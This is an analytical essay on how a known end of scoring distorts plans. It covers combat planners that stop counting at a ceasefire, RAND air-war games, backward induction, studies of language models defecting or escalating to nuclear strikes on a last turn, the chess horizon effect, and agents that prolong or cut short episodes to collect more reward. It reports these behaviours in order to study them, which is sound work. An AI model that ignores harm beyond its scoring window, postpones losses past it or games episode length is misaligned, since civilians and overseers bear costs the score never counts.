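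The combat simulators stop well short of six months. The turnpike results offer little help over the roughly eight hours of a TigerClaw battle in OpSim. They bound the time a plan spends away from its steady state, but a short battle may end before that much time has passed. It's also unclear what the steady state of a battle would be, since both sides are trying to end it.

A combat planner whose score always stops at the ceasefire also loses the protection of a moving window. Its window shrinks as the ceasefire approaches, and it carries out every decision up to the last one.

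A combat score that stops at the ceasefire counts more of the harm from decisions made early in a long campaign. Suppose the residents' losses count from the moment the grid fails, even during the fighting, and the attacker still loses 40 units by sparing the grid. If the choice comes six months before the ceasefire, the score includes 48 units of extra losses from wrecking the grid, so the planner spares it. With only two months left, the score includes 16 units, and the planner wrecks it. The attack on the last defended city may end the war, so a decision like this one would come close to the point where scoring stops.

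A planner also cannot count on correcting an early mistake. A drained battery can recharge within hours or days, and the language school could hire more instructors in its fourth year, but nobody can bring back people who died because a hospital lost power, no matter when in the war the grid failed.

Some harm also goes unscored no matter how early the decision that causes it is made. A minefield laid on the first day of a war may kill few civilians while the fighting keeps them away, and many more once they return to their farms. A longer campaign wouldn't add those later deaths to the combat score, which would include them only if scoring continued after people went home.

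## How optimal plans change as a known end approaches

A planner that spares the city's grid six months before the ceasefire, but would wreck it two months before, is applying one rule on two dates. Sparing the grid is an investment, and an investment that costs $c$ now and returns $b$ at each of $k$ later steps has a net value of

$$bk - c$$

and pays only if $k$ is greater than $c/b$. As the end approaches, $k$ shrinks, and every such investment stops paying at some point. On the last step $k$ is zero, so none of them pays.

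The best action in a finite problem depends on the time left as well as on the state, so the policy must be $\pi_t(s)$ instead of $\pi(s)$. In an endless discounted problem whose rules never change, the same policy can be optimal at every step because the remaining horizon is always the same length. An agent that can't observe the time has to compromise between the actions that are best at different times. The squad agent in AGAMOTTO receives only two positions, so it can't tell how close it is to the time limit or learn to act differently near it.

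### A sortie example worked by hand

Air forces face a simple version of this choice. They can use aircraft for ground support, attacking enemy troops to help in the current battle, or for counter-air, bombing enemy airfields to weaken the enemy's later strikes.

The numbers in this example are simplified and don't come from a real model. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. A ground-support sortie earns 1 unit, and a counter-air sortie destroys an enemy aircraft that would have done 0.4 units of damage in each later strike.

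| Strikes still to come | Damage a counter-air sortie prevents | Gain from a ground-support sortie | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.6 | 1 | Counter-air |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | Counter-air |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | Ground support |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | Ground support |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Ground support |

Counter-air strikes are worthwhile only if at least three more strikes will follow, so the last three should all support ground forces. In a ten-strike campaign, the air force should bomb airfields for the first seven strikes, as long as enemy aircraft remain, and then switch to ground support, even if nothing about the enemy has changed.

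Now suppose the end date is wrong. The air force flies ten sorties per strike, and the enemy has 30 aircraft and never replaces any. A planner that expects three strikes assigns every sortie to ground support. It earns 30 units and suffers 36 in damage, for a total of −6. Bombing airfields would have earned nothing and suffered 12, 8 and 4 units of damage in successive strikes, for a total of −24. If the war does end after three strikes, ground support is better by 18 units.

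If the war goes on, the enemy air force is intact at the start of the fourth strike. Suppose the planner then learns there will be ten strikes in all and spends the next three on the airfields.

| Order of missions | Total if the war ends after 3 strikes | Total if it lasts 10 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Ground support for 3 strikes, then airfields for 3, then ground support | −6 | 10 |
| Airfields for 3 strikes, then ground support | −24 | 46 |

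Both orders use three of the ten strikes on airfields and earn 70 units from the other seven. The first order suffers 36 more units of damage because the enemy flies at full strength for three extra strikes.

The outcome is worse if the end keeps moving back. A planner that is told before every strike that no more than three remain will never bomb an airfield. After twelve strikes it has gained 120 units and lost 144, for a net total of −24. Bombing the airfields first would have given a net total of 66.

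### RAND's air campaign games

The enemy in the hand-worked example only absorbs losses. During the 1950s, mathematicians at RAND, a research corporation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, studied the same choice against an enemy who also makes choices. Dresher (1954), in *Optimal Tactics in a Multistrike Air Campaign*, analyzed a campaign with a fixed number of strikes and derived the best tactics from the rates at which each side loses aircraft. Fulkerson and Johnson (1957), in *A Tactical Air Game*, solved the case in which those rates are equal, for both finite and infinite campaigns. Leger (1979), in *An Examination and Evaluation of the Concepts of the Tactical Air War*, summarizes their finite solution, which has the same switch as the hand-worked example: attack air bases up to a certain period, then fly close support for the troops until the end.

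In *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (1959), Berkovitz and Dresher added air defense as a third task. Counter-air missions destroy enemy forces, air defense reduces the effect of the enemy's counter-air missions, and only ground support adds to the payoff. Their *A Multimove Infinite Game with Linear Payoff* (1960) presents the mathematics separately, with the tasks reduced to attacking, defending and scoring.

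At each move, Blue has a force of size $p$ and assigns $x$ to attack and $u$ to defense, leaving $p - x - u$ to score. Red has $q$ and assigns $y$ to attack and $w$ to defense. Both choose at the same time, knowing the current forces and everything that has happened so far. Each unit of defense cancels one unit of attack, and each unit of attack that gets through removes one enemy unit from all later moves. The payoff to Blue is the sum over all $N$ moves of

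$$(p - x - u) - (q - y - w)$$

Red's payoff is the negative of this. Neither side gets anything for the forces it still has after the last move.

Berkovitz and Dresher prove that both sides should put everything into scoring on the last two moves. A unit that attacks on the second-to-last move gives up 1 point and can prevent at most 1, so it breaks even at best. A unit that attacks one move earlier can prevent 2, which makes attacking worthwhile. The switch to scoring comes one move later than in the hand-worked example because each enemy unit here does 1 point of harm per move instead of 0.4.

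Earlier in the game, the weaker side must choose at random. Take three moves, with 200 aircraft for Blue and 100 for Red, and apply the rules by hand:

| Red's first move | Blue's best reply if it knows Red's move | Blue's total over three moves |
|---|---|---|
| All on scoring | 100 attack, 100 score | 400 |
| All on attack | 100 attack, 100 defend | 400 |
| All on defense | 200 score | 400 |
| Attack or defense, by the toss of a coin | 100 attack, 100 score | 300 |

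If Blue can predict Red's move, it gets 400. Red's coin toss between attacking and defending holds Blue to 300, because a reply that does well against an attack does badly against a defense. Blue can guarantee at least 300 by attacking with 100 aircraft and scoring with the rest, so it doesn't need to hide its plan. In longer games, the odds of Red's coin toss change with the number of moves left and the ratio of the two forces.

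That ratio also determines whether either side supports the ground troops early on. According to Leger, when it is below about 2.7 to 1, both sides use their early strikes only for counter-air and air defense. Above that, the stronger side divides its aircraft among counter-air, air defense, and ground support, while the weaker side commits its whole force to a single task picked at random.

RAND's last game in the series separates bombers, which can fly counter-air or ground support, from fighters, which can fly air defense or ground support. *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War* (1960) reports that the best plan is to concentrate all resources on ground support during the last strikes. During the early strikes, both the stronger and the weaker side must randomize.

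The developers of ATACM, a 1970s air campaign model for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, avoided random plans partly because they thought commanders might abhor them. In *On MaxMin and MinMax Strategies in Multi-Stage Games and ATACM*, Anderson, Bracken and colleagues (1976) reply that commanders do try to be unpredictable and to exploit a predictable enemy. They treat randomizing as an imperfect way to represent surprise. They also point out that a 30-day war with three raids a day into two areas involves 180 separate decisions, so the enemy would have plenty of time to notice if a side always made the cautious choice.

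Surprise has no value in the last strikes of these games because each side knows what the other will do and neither could gain by doing anything else.

### How later models handled the last day

By the 1970s, analysts were running much more detailed versions on computers. One was OPTSA, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that serves the Pentagon. Analysts there used it to study the cost and effectiveness of NATO's aircraft shelters and air defenses, so how it treated the last day could affect spending.

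*Revised OPTSA Model* (Anderson, Bracken and Schwartz, 1975) describes a war of fixed length with up to three periods. At the start of each period, each side divides its general-purpose aircraft among supporting troops, attacking air bases, and intercepting aircraft, and keeps that division until the period ends. The program works backward from the last period, as in dynamic programming.

A model with long periods may not show the final switch. Suppose, with the sortie numbers used above, that the last period contains ten strikes and that the enemy has plenty of aircraft. A sortie flown in every strike earns 10 units if it always goes to ground support and 18 if it always goes to counter-air. Switching to ground support after the seventh strike would earn 19.8, but a model that allows only one division of sorties per period can't represent that switch. Its best plan would be to bomb airfields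 through the last day, when doing so gains nothing. If the last period had only three strikes, the best plan would be ground support throughout. If the output has no final switch, an analyst can't conclude from this that the model's objective includes value after the war.

The original OPTSA could score a war by the position of the front line, the difference in total firepower, or the difference in air firepower alone. Analysts usually took the score on the last day. The revised version can also count surviving aircraft, with weights that the user supplies. Anderson and colleagues warn that the same data can produce widely different strategies under different measures. Changing a few weights could therefore reverse a study's advice about the last week of a war, even if the aircraft and the enemy stayed the same.

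Anderson and colleagues list the fixed end among OPTSA's limitations, because modeling a 30-day war is equivalent to assuming that the war is certain to last through day 30 and then stop. They would have preferred to weight each day's firepower by the chance that the war is still going on. They clearly didn't regard the fixed end date as a feature of real wars, though they didn't call the final switch an artifact.

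The US Air Force's model, TAC CONTENDER, included a correction in its payoff. Leger describes the payoff as the sum of the daily differences between the two sides' bomb tonnage over $n$ days, plus a "potential value" for day $n+1$. Aircraft that survive the last scored day therefore still add to the payoff, which reduces the incentive to sacrifice them. ATACM left any correction to its users, who could set a weight for each stage of the war.

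Leger also objects that tons of ordnance are a proxy for success on the ground and don't show who won the battle. The same objection applies to the RAND games, which reward the number of aircraft sent to help the troops, whatever the troops achieve. A planner could therefore switch at exactly the right time to something of little use.

### When the final switch is sound

Switching to ground support makes sense if the war ends on the expected date and surviving forces have no further use. Bombing an airfield on the last day would then prevent no later attacks and would waste sorties that the troops needed. If the ceasefire freezes the front line, a last effort on the ground may be very valuable.

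An agreed ceasefire might satisfy the first condition. The second is much harder, because aircraft that survive one war can be used to deter or start the next, and they affect the terms each side can demand in the meantime. Both conditions apply to the enemy's aircraft as well as one's own. A planner that ignores the surviving aircraft on both sides may leave its side with a slightly better front line but an undamaged enemy air force.

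The loss from being wrong about the date depends on the direction of the error. In the hand-worked example, preparing for a longer war that doesn't come loses 18 units, while preparing for a short war that continues loses 36, so attacking the airfields first is the better choice once the chance of seven more strikes exceeds one in three.

In *Application of Differential Games to Problems of Military Conflict*, Taylor (1970) compared battles of fixed duration with fights to the finish, using equations in which each side's losses depend on the enemy's strength. The best choice of targets could differ between the two, and could also depend on how the objective values the survivors. Taylor concluded that choosing between a fixed duration and a fight to the finish may itself be an important decision in a defense study.

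In one of Taylor's problems, a force must choose which of several kinds of enemy weapon to shoot at. If the objective values each target in proportion to the rate at which it kills the force's own troops, the priorities never switch. Suppose instead that enemy mortars cause heavy losses but earn few points when destroyed, while enemy tanks cause lighter losses and earn many points. Early in the battle it's best to shoot at the mortars, because each one would go on killing for hours. In the last minutes the mortars have little time left to do harm, so it's better to shoot at the tanks, which earn more points. If the points matched the harm, the mortars would come first at both times. A sudden change of targets near the end can therefore be a sign that the objective values things differently at the end than during the battle.

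Taylor also considered a side with too little ammunition for a battle of fixed length. If its fire is equally effective throughout, its best policy is to shoot as fast as possible until it runs out. Taylor found this model not very realistic and went on to cases in which effectiveness varies with time or distance. Running out also carries no penalty in a model where nobody needs ammunition after the battle.

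The city's power grid fails the second condition outright, since the residents still need it after the ceasefire.

### Backward induction between two players

In the air games, a known end changes only the last few strikes. It can change much more when two sides cooperate only because each expects something from the other later, as when enemies exchange prisoners in batches.

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Repeating the game gives them a reason to cooperate, since each can punish a defection in later rounds.

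Suppose they play exactly ten rounds and both know it. Neither can punish a defection in round 10, because no rounds follow it, so both defect there. Since both will defect in round 10 anyway, cooperating in round 9 can't earn a reward, and both defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. This is backward induction, the same procedure as dynamic programming but with two players. Each player ends up with 10 points, whereas steady cooperation would have given each 30.

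This argument doesn't rule out investing in counter-air, because the return doesn't depend on anyone else cooperating. A destroyed aircraft stays destroyed, and if enough strikes remain, the benefit outweighs the effort of destroying it. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating benefits a player only if it leads the other player to cooperate later, so once neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, neither has a reason to in the round before.

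People don't behave quite like this. In *End behavior in sequences of finite Prisoner's Dilemma supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 subjects played 25 ten-round games against changing, anonymous partners. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected. A player whose partner had defected first tended to plan to defect earlier in the next game.

The shift happens because each player does best by defecting one round before the other. Against a partner who will cooperate until somebody defects, defecting in round 10 earns 32 points instead of 30. Against a partner who plans to defect in round 10, starting to defect in round 9 earns 30 points, while waiting until round 10 earns 28. If both players keep learning this, cooperation ends earlier and earlier.

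Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed earlier experiments and ran a new one with games of four and eight rounds. Contrary to what backward induction predicts, people's willingness to cooperate at the start depended on the payoffs and the length of the game. But in every version, players came to use a threshold strategy, cooperating as long as their partner did until a certain round and then defecting. Among pairs that had established cooperation, the first defection came earlier as players gained experience, but this change was slow, and in many games players still cooperated in the early rounds. A program that computes its plan backward from the last round doesn't need this experience. If it models its opponent as planning the same way, it will defect in round 1 of its first game.

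## How language models act when they know the last turn

A language model generates text that fits its instructions and its training, and doesn't normally calculate its moves backward from the last round. Its training text includes both game theory textbooks and many accounts of people who ran out of time, so telling a model which turn is the last can change its behavior for more than one reason.

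A language model may have learned enough game theory to apply it. If so, its behavior should change only when the incentives change, and it should make the same choice when the same game is described differently. It may instead imitate people, in which case its cooperation should fall near the end, but not to zero, as people's usually does. Or it may respond to the wording, so that a phrase such as "the game may continue" changes its choice even though the incentives are the same. A designer who wants to prevent a destructive last move needs to know which explanation is right, because rewriting the prompt may help if the model is responding to wording, but not if it is correctly following an objective that rewards that move.

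### Ten-round games with a stated end

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tests 25 models on 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Before each move, the model receives the rules, the history so far, the current round number and the total number of rounds. The options have neutral labels such as J and F, so the words "cooperate" and "defect" can't influence the choice.

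The table gives the share of games in which some of the models cooperated:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

In each of the first nine rounds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its 61 games. In the tenth and last round, it cooperated in none. This is close to textbook play. Its opponents were programs with fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Defecting only in the last round earns the most against tit-for-tat, as it does against the cooperative partner described earlier. Defecting in every round against tit-for-tat earns 14 points,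 less than half as much. The model's explanations also changed, from "trust" and "reputation" in the earlier rounds to "strategic" and "defect" in the last.

Imitation of people is a weaker explanation for Gemini's behavior, because people still cooperate about 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. But the result doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to defecting, since a memorized rule to defect in the last round would produce the same moves.

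Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows almost no reaction to the end, and its cooperation rate hardly changed between rounds 9 and 10. The rate fell from 100% to about 57% over the ten rounds, but most of that fall came early and probably reflects its opponents, some of which defect often whatever the other player does. It cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. Affonso suggests that the model may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, since its explanations mention fairness even in the last round, but can't rule out that it is just not inclined to apply backward induction here.

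GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, defected almost every time from the first round. Backward induction predicts this when both players use it, but defecting from the start is a poor reply to tit-for-tat. The model also cooperated at nearly the same rate whether its opponent had just cooperated or defected, which looks more like a fixed habit than a calculation.

Behavior in the last round can change from one version of a model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation nearly halved in round 10, while Sonnet 4.6's stayed the same. An armed force that checked one version for last-turn behavior would need to check its replacement too. The figures for the most advanced models are rough, because Affonso ran each game against each fixed opponent only once and never had these models play each other.

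### Games that end at random

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared fixed and random endings by repeating an earlier experiment with six language models in place of people. The prompt gave either the number of rounds in a prisoner's dilemma game or the probability that the game would continue after each round, which they set so that both kinds of game had the same average length.

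| Average length | People, fixed end | People, random end | Models, fixed end | Models, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10.3% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| 2 rounds | 10.1% | 27.4% | 21.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 rounds | 21.4% | 37.6% | 24.0% | 37.8% |

The percentages are rates of cooperation. In the top row, the random version had a zero chance of continuing, so both versions were the same one-round game. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt described a chance of continuing. The gap between the two versions was 17 percentage points when no future round was possible and 14 to 17 points when more rounds were possible. This is strong evidence that at least some models respond to the wording.

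Nearly all of the one-round gap came from two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 37.5% to 100% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 25% to 62.5%. The other four averaged about 9% in both versions. Two of those four, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to reason at length before answering, and they defected almost every time in both versions. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their exact rates are weak evidence of how current systems behave.

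Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which the prompt gave the chance that the game would stop after each round. The incentive to cooperate depends heavily on that chance. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. The points below are the expected totals against such an opponent, leaving aside a cap of 30 rounds:

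| Chance of stopping after each round | Points for always cooperating | Points for always defecting | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed when defection became the better choice, as expected if it had learned game theory. About three-quarters of the moves in that tournament were opening moves, made before the opponent had done anything, so the model must have been responding mainly to the stated odds. GPT-4o mini received the same odds and cooperated more. Successful strategies gained places between phases of the tournament. Gemini went from 2 of the 24 places to 16, and GPT-4o mini lost all of its places. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

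Some smaller models ignore the horizon. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models in a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each player receives 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, so a contributor loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the group as a whole gains. Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, responded to the type of ending, and only in its instruction-trained version. That version contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game ended at random than when it had a fixed end.

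When the prompt said which round was the last, even the large model contributed its usual amount in that round at all but one of the settings that control the randomness of its answers. People in the same game contribute about 0.9 tokens less each round, while the Qwen models' contributions stayed level or rose. Teo concludes that the large model recognizes the general kind of game and recalls a suitable level of cooperation, without working through the rounds.

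Teo also suggests that defecting in the last round may require a more capable model than any of these, which would fit the results for Gemini 3 Pro. But Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable than Qwen 2.5 and largely ignores the last round too, so capability can't be the whole explanation. Training must also affect how a model acts when it knows the game is ending.

### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

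In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) moved from abstract games to military ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In three of them, a model played a copy of itself. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time.

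The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models see only verbal descriptions, but Payne gives each action a value from −95 to 1,000. Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward has a value of 175, a first tactical nuclear strike 450, and a threat to destroy the opponent's cities 850. The side that escalates further usually gains territory, and a lead of 5 points wins the game outright.

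Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine were "open-ended", although the models knew that these would stop after 40 turns at most. The win counts below leave out the games between copies of the same model:

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
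| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. Its median peak (the median of the highest levels it reached in each game) rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. It reached 450 or higher in every deadline game but in only 17% of the open-ended ones. The averages suggest that the deadline brought GPT-5.2 up to the level the other two already played at. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game, so its worse record under a deadline is probably due more to its opponents. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three of their deadline games.

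Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright. In a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won that game too.

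Under the rules of the simulation, these late escalations were good play. Nuclear combat destroys much of both sides' forces, but that loss matters only if there is another turn, and none follows the deadline. The final score counts territory and subtracts nothing for deaths or damage to the land. GPT-5.2 won under the same kind of accounting that makes Plan F look better than Plan S. To this extent, its behavior fits learned game theory, because the deadline did change the incentives.

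The open-ended games complicate this explanation because they also had a last turn, turn 40, which two of them reached. In one, Claude described its position as catastrophic and announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, but threatened GPT-5.2's cities instead, and won. In the other, two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, although one of them had been slowly losing territory throughout. If GPT-5.2 escalated whenever it was behind on a last turn, the losing copy should have escalated on turn 40. A last turn may affect GPT-5.2 more when the prompt emphasizes it, though two games are very little evidence.

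The deadline prompts also differed from the others in much more than the deadline. In the mineral contest, the winner takes everything. In another scenario, defeat would bring the imprisonment or execution of the country's leaders, and "all options must be considered". In a third, a nuclear attack is imminent, and the prompt states that success requires decisive nuclear action. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4 of that scenario, and GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning on turn 5, ten turns before the deadline. The wording of the prompt could easily explain these moves, which came too early for the end of scoring to explain.

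Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The sample is also small, though luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, the chance that none came in the four open-ended games would have been about 3%. More games of the same design would still not show whether the deadlines or the stakes caused the difference.

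GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, although two of its games ended that way. In the simulation, each nuclear-level action has a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a wider campaign of tactical strikes, which it had described as limited to military targets, in the other. Accidents raised both to the maximum. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

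Payne argues that training on human ratings taught GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint, which a sufficiently urgent deadline can overcome. Outsiders can't check this without details of the training, and it leaves open why a deadline would have that effect. The model may be imitating people, but this is especially hard to assess because the study had no human players for comparison. The two leaders' profiles draw on the American and Soviet sides of the early Cold War, and books about that period contain many last chances and ultimatums.

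A cleaner experiment would keep the crisis and the stakes the same and vary only the number of turns. If a model escalated on the last turn whether the game lasted 12 turns or 40, it would probably be following the incentives. A second version could fix the number of turns and vary only how urgently the prompt describes the deadline, so that any change in behavior would be a response to the wording.

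### Hiding the end date

An obvious remedy is to hide from the model when scoring stops, so that it can't save its worst move for the last turn. This would probably help most with a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which stopped cooperating exactly on the last round. It might also restrain GPT-5.2, although the open-ended games don't establish that the missing deadline kept it cautious. It would do little for Claude Sonnet 4, which escalated about as far without a deadline as with one, or for the smaller Qwen models, which ignored the horizon.

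A designer could leave the end date out of the prompt or replace it with a probability of ending. If the prompt gives neither, the model may guess when the end will come, and the guess may differ between models or between runs of the same model. Giving a probability avoids this, but the model may still treat each round as the last. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost all the time when the game had a 75% chance of ending after every round. A random end encourages cooperation only if the model expects enough of the game to remain.

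Knowing the date can also be useful. In the earlier sortie example, an air force that didn't know the date would have to guess when to switch to ground support or give up the gain from switching. A planner that doesn't know about an agreed ceasefire may schedule an attack or a supply convoy for the day after it. The staff would also have trouble hiding the deadline, since it is likely to appear in the orders and timetables they give the planner.

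Hiding the deadline only during tests would be worse than not hiding it at all. Anyone who had seen only GPT-5.2's open-ended games would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne recommends testing models under different time frames as well as in different scenarios. Testers could run an AI military planner through the same operation with a near deadline, a distant one and none, then compare the choices it makes in the final turns.

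Even if the ceasefire date is hidden from the planner, its score still leaves out everything after the ceasefire. Suppose again that the residents' losses count from when the grid fails until the ceasefire, and that sparing the grid lowers the planner's score by 40 units but saves 8 units a month. If the war has a 10% chance of ending after each month, the expected savings last ten months and total 80 units, so the planner spares the grid. If the chance is 25%, they last four months and total 32 units, so the planner wrecks it. Neither calculation includes the savings after the ceasefire. If the residents' losses begin only at the ceasefire, as in the original version of the two plans, hiding the date changes nothing, and the planner still picks Plan F.

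A planner may also be able to infer that the end is near without being given a date. If scoring stops when the enemy's last unit is destroyed, a planner that tracks enemy units can count how many remain. Its actions help destroy them, so it may have some control over when scoring stops.

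## Moving costs past the boundary and choosing when to stop

A planner can exploit the end of its horizon as well as ignore what happens after it. It can accept a small loss now to delay a larger one until after scoring ends. If its actions can end the episode, it can also choose when scoring stops. Chess programmers encountered the problem of postponed losses more than fifty years ago.

### The horizon effect in chess

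Early chess programs looked a few plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) and then scored the position, mainly by counting pieces. Berliner named the resulting errors the "horizon effect" in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and illustrated it in *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) with a position in which White is bound to lose a bishop. A black pawn attacks the bishop, and if the bishop retreats, Black traps it by pushing a second pawn.

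A program that searches three plies first tries the retreat. Black pushes the pawn, White makes some other move, and Black can now take the bishop, so the program counts it as lost. It then tries pushing a White pawn to attack a black knight. Black takes that pawn, and the bishop retreats. That uses up the three plies, and Black has no capture that wins the bishop, so the program records the loss of only a pawn. This is better than losing a bishop, so it plays the pawn move.

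On the next turn the bishop is still in danger, and the program gives up a rook for a black bishop to gain another move. On the usual scale, a pawn is worth 1 point, a bishop or knight 3 and a rook 5. The program has now given up 3 points to postpone a loss of 3, and it will lose the bishop anyway. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

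*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) describes a position from the 1980s that Black wins easily by accepting the loss of a rook. Many programs of the time gave up four pawns to delay the loss, and ended with a draw. Friedel provoked the same mistake in a popular chess computer. In a losing position, Friedel left the computer's doomed knight on the board instead of taking it. The computer gave up its pawns to keep the knight a little longer, and the game was drawn. An enemy who knew a military planner's horizon might do something similar by keeping a threat just inside it.

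Berliner also describes a "positive" horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain too early because a later one would fall outside its search. In one example, White can advance a pawn at once and win a knight for it, but two quiet bishop moves would instead force the pawn through to become a queen. Likewise, a planner with a 30-day window could storm a town on day 29 even though the town would have surrendered on day 40.

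Searching deeper helps a great deal. Friedel couldn't get a modern engine to repeat the rook mistake, even when he gave it only a thousandth of a second per move. But Berliner notes that searching two plies deeper catches only threats that take one move to carry out, so the search still misses slower threats.

The same thing can happen in the city. Suppose that scoring stops three months after the ceasefire, and that the main pumping station will fail in the third month, causing 30 units of harm. Diverting fuel from the hospitals would cause 5 units of harm and keep the station running until the fourth month. The planner diverts the fuel because its score then includes 5 units of harm instead of 30, although the residents suffer 35. Delaying the failure can be worthwhile if a repair crew arrives in the meantime, but the planner would divert the fuel whether or not a crew was coming.

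### Searching until the position is quiet

The classic remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the depth limit in unsettled positions. A chess program that stops searching just after its queen takes a protected pawn records a gain of 1 point and misses the loss of the queen on the next move. A quiescence search follows captures like these, skips most other moves, and counts the pieces when no further capture would help the side to move. It takes little computation because few moves are captures and each capture removes a piece.

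The program in Berliner's bishop example already used a quiescence search. It still failed because the search skipped the move that traps the bishop, since that move captures nothing. Berliner concludes that everything in the score has to be quiet before the program uses the score. One proposed remedy is to apply the same rules to the extended search as to the main one. Another is for the program to keep a description of each danger it finds and check for that danger again before scoring.

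A planner that applied the standard of a captures-only search would treat a city as quiet as soon as the shooting stops. A better standard would include power, water, hospitals and unexploded shells, but the designer would still have to define quiet. If quiet means that monthly losses have stopped changing, Plan F qualifies immediately, because it loses a steady 10 units a month. A planner that stopped after three months of level losses would still choose Plan F, since Plan S needs five months to catch up. If quiet means that the losses have ended, the planner has to follow both plans for all 120 months. The designer could also have the planner stop when losses level off and estimate the remaining losses, which amounts to using a terminal value.

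The longer search need not take much computation. After the ceasefire, the simulator could stop modeling individual vehicles and aircraft and track only the slow systems, one month at a time. Berliner's list of dangers would also work fairly well here. The planner could record a cracked dam, a minefield or an unpaid militia during the fighting, and track each until somebody has dealt with it.

### When the agent can end the episode

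An agent that can end its episode compares the reward for ending now with what it would earn by going on. Suppose it would otherwise continue for $n$ steps at a reward of $r$ per step. If $E$ is the final reward for ending now and $L$ is the final reward for ending later, then without discounting it ends now if

$$E > nr + L$$

A planner that loses 1 unit of reward a day and expects 60 more days of fighting, with no final reward, has $r = -1$, $n = 60$ and $L = 0$. It will accept any ending that loses it less than 60 units. If it instead gained 1 unit a day, for example for holding ground, it would keep the war going unless ending it gained more than 60 units.

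Penalizing each day of war is reasonable, since each day does harm and a planner should accept some sacrifices to shorten the war. The penalty causes trouble when a way of ending the war seems to do little harm only because the harm comes later.

Researchers have seen agents both prolong episodes and end them early. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. A second program scores each move by how closely it resembles the expert's, and the final state implicitly gets zero. One common scoring formula never gives negative scores, so longer episodes tend to earn more. In a three-state example, the expert reaches the goal in two moves, worth 0.3 and 0.477. An agent that steps back once and repeats the first move before finishing collects the 0.3 twice. With a discount factor of 0.99, it earns about 1.06, compared with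 the expert's 0.77. Another formula gives only negative scores, which encourages agents to end the episode early. Under a third, whose scores tend to start out negative, agents commonly finished early instead of learning to imitate the expert.

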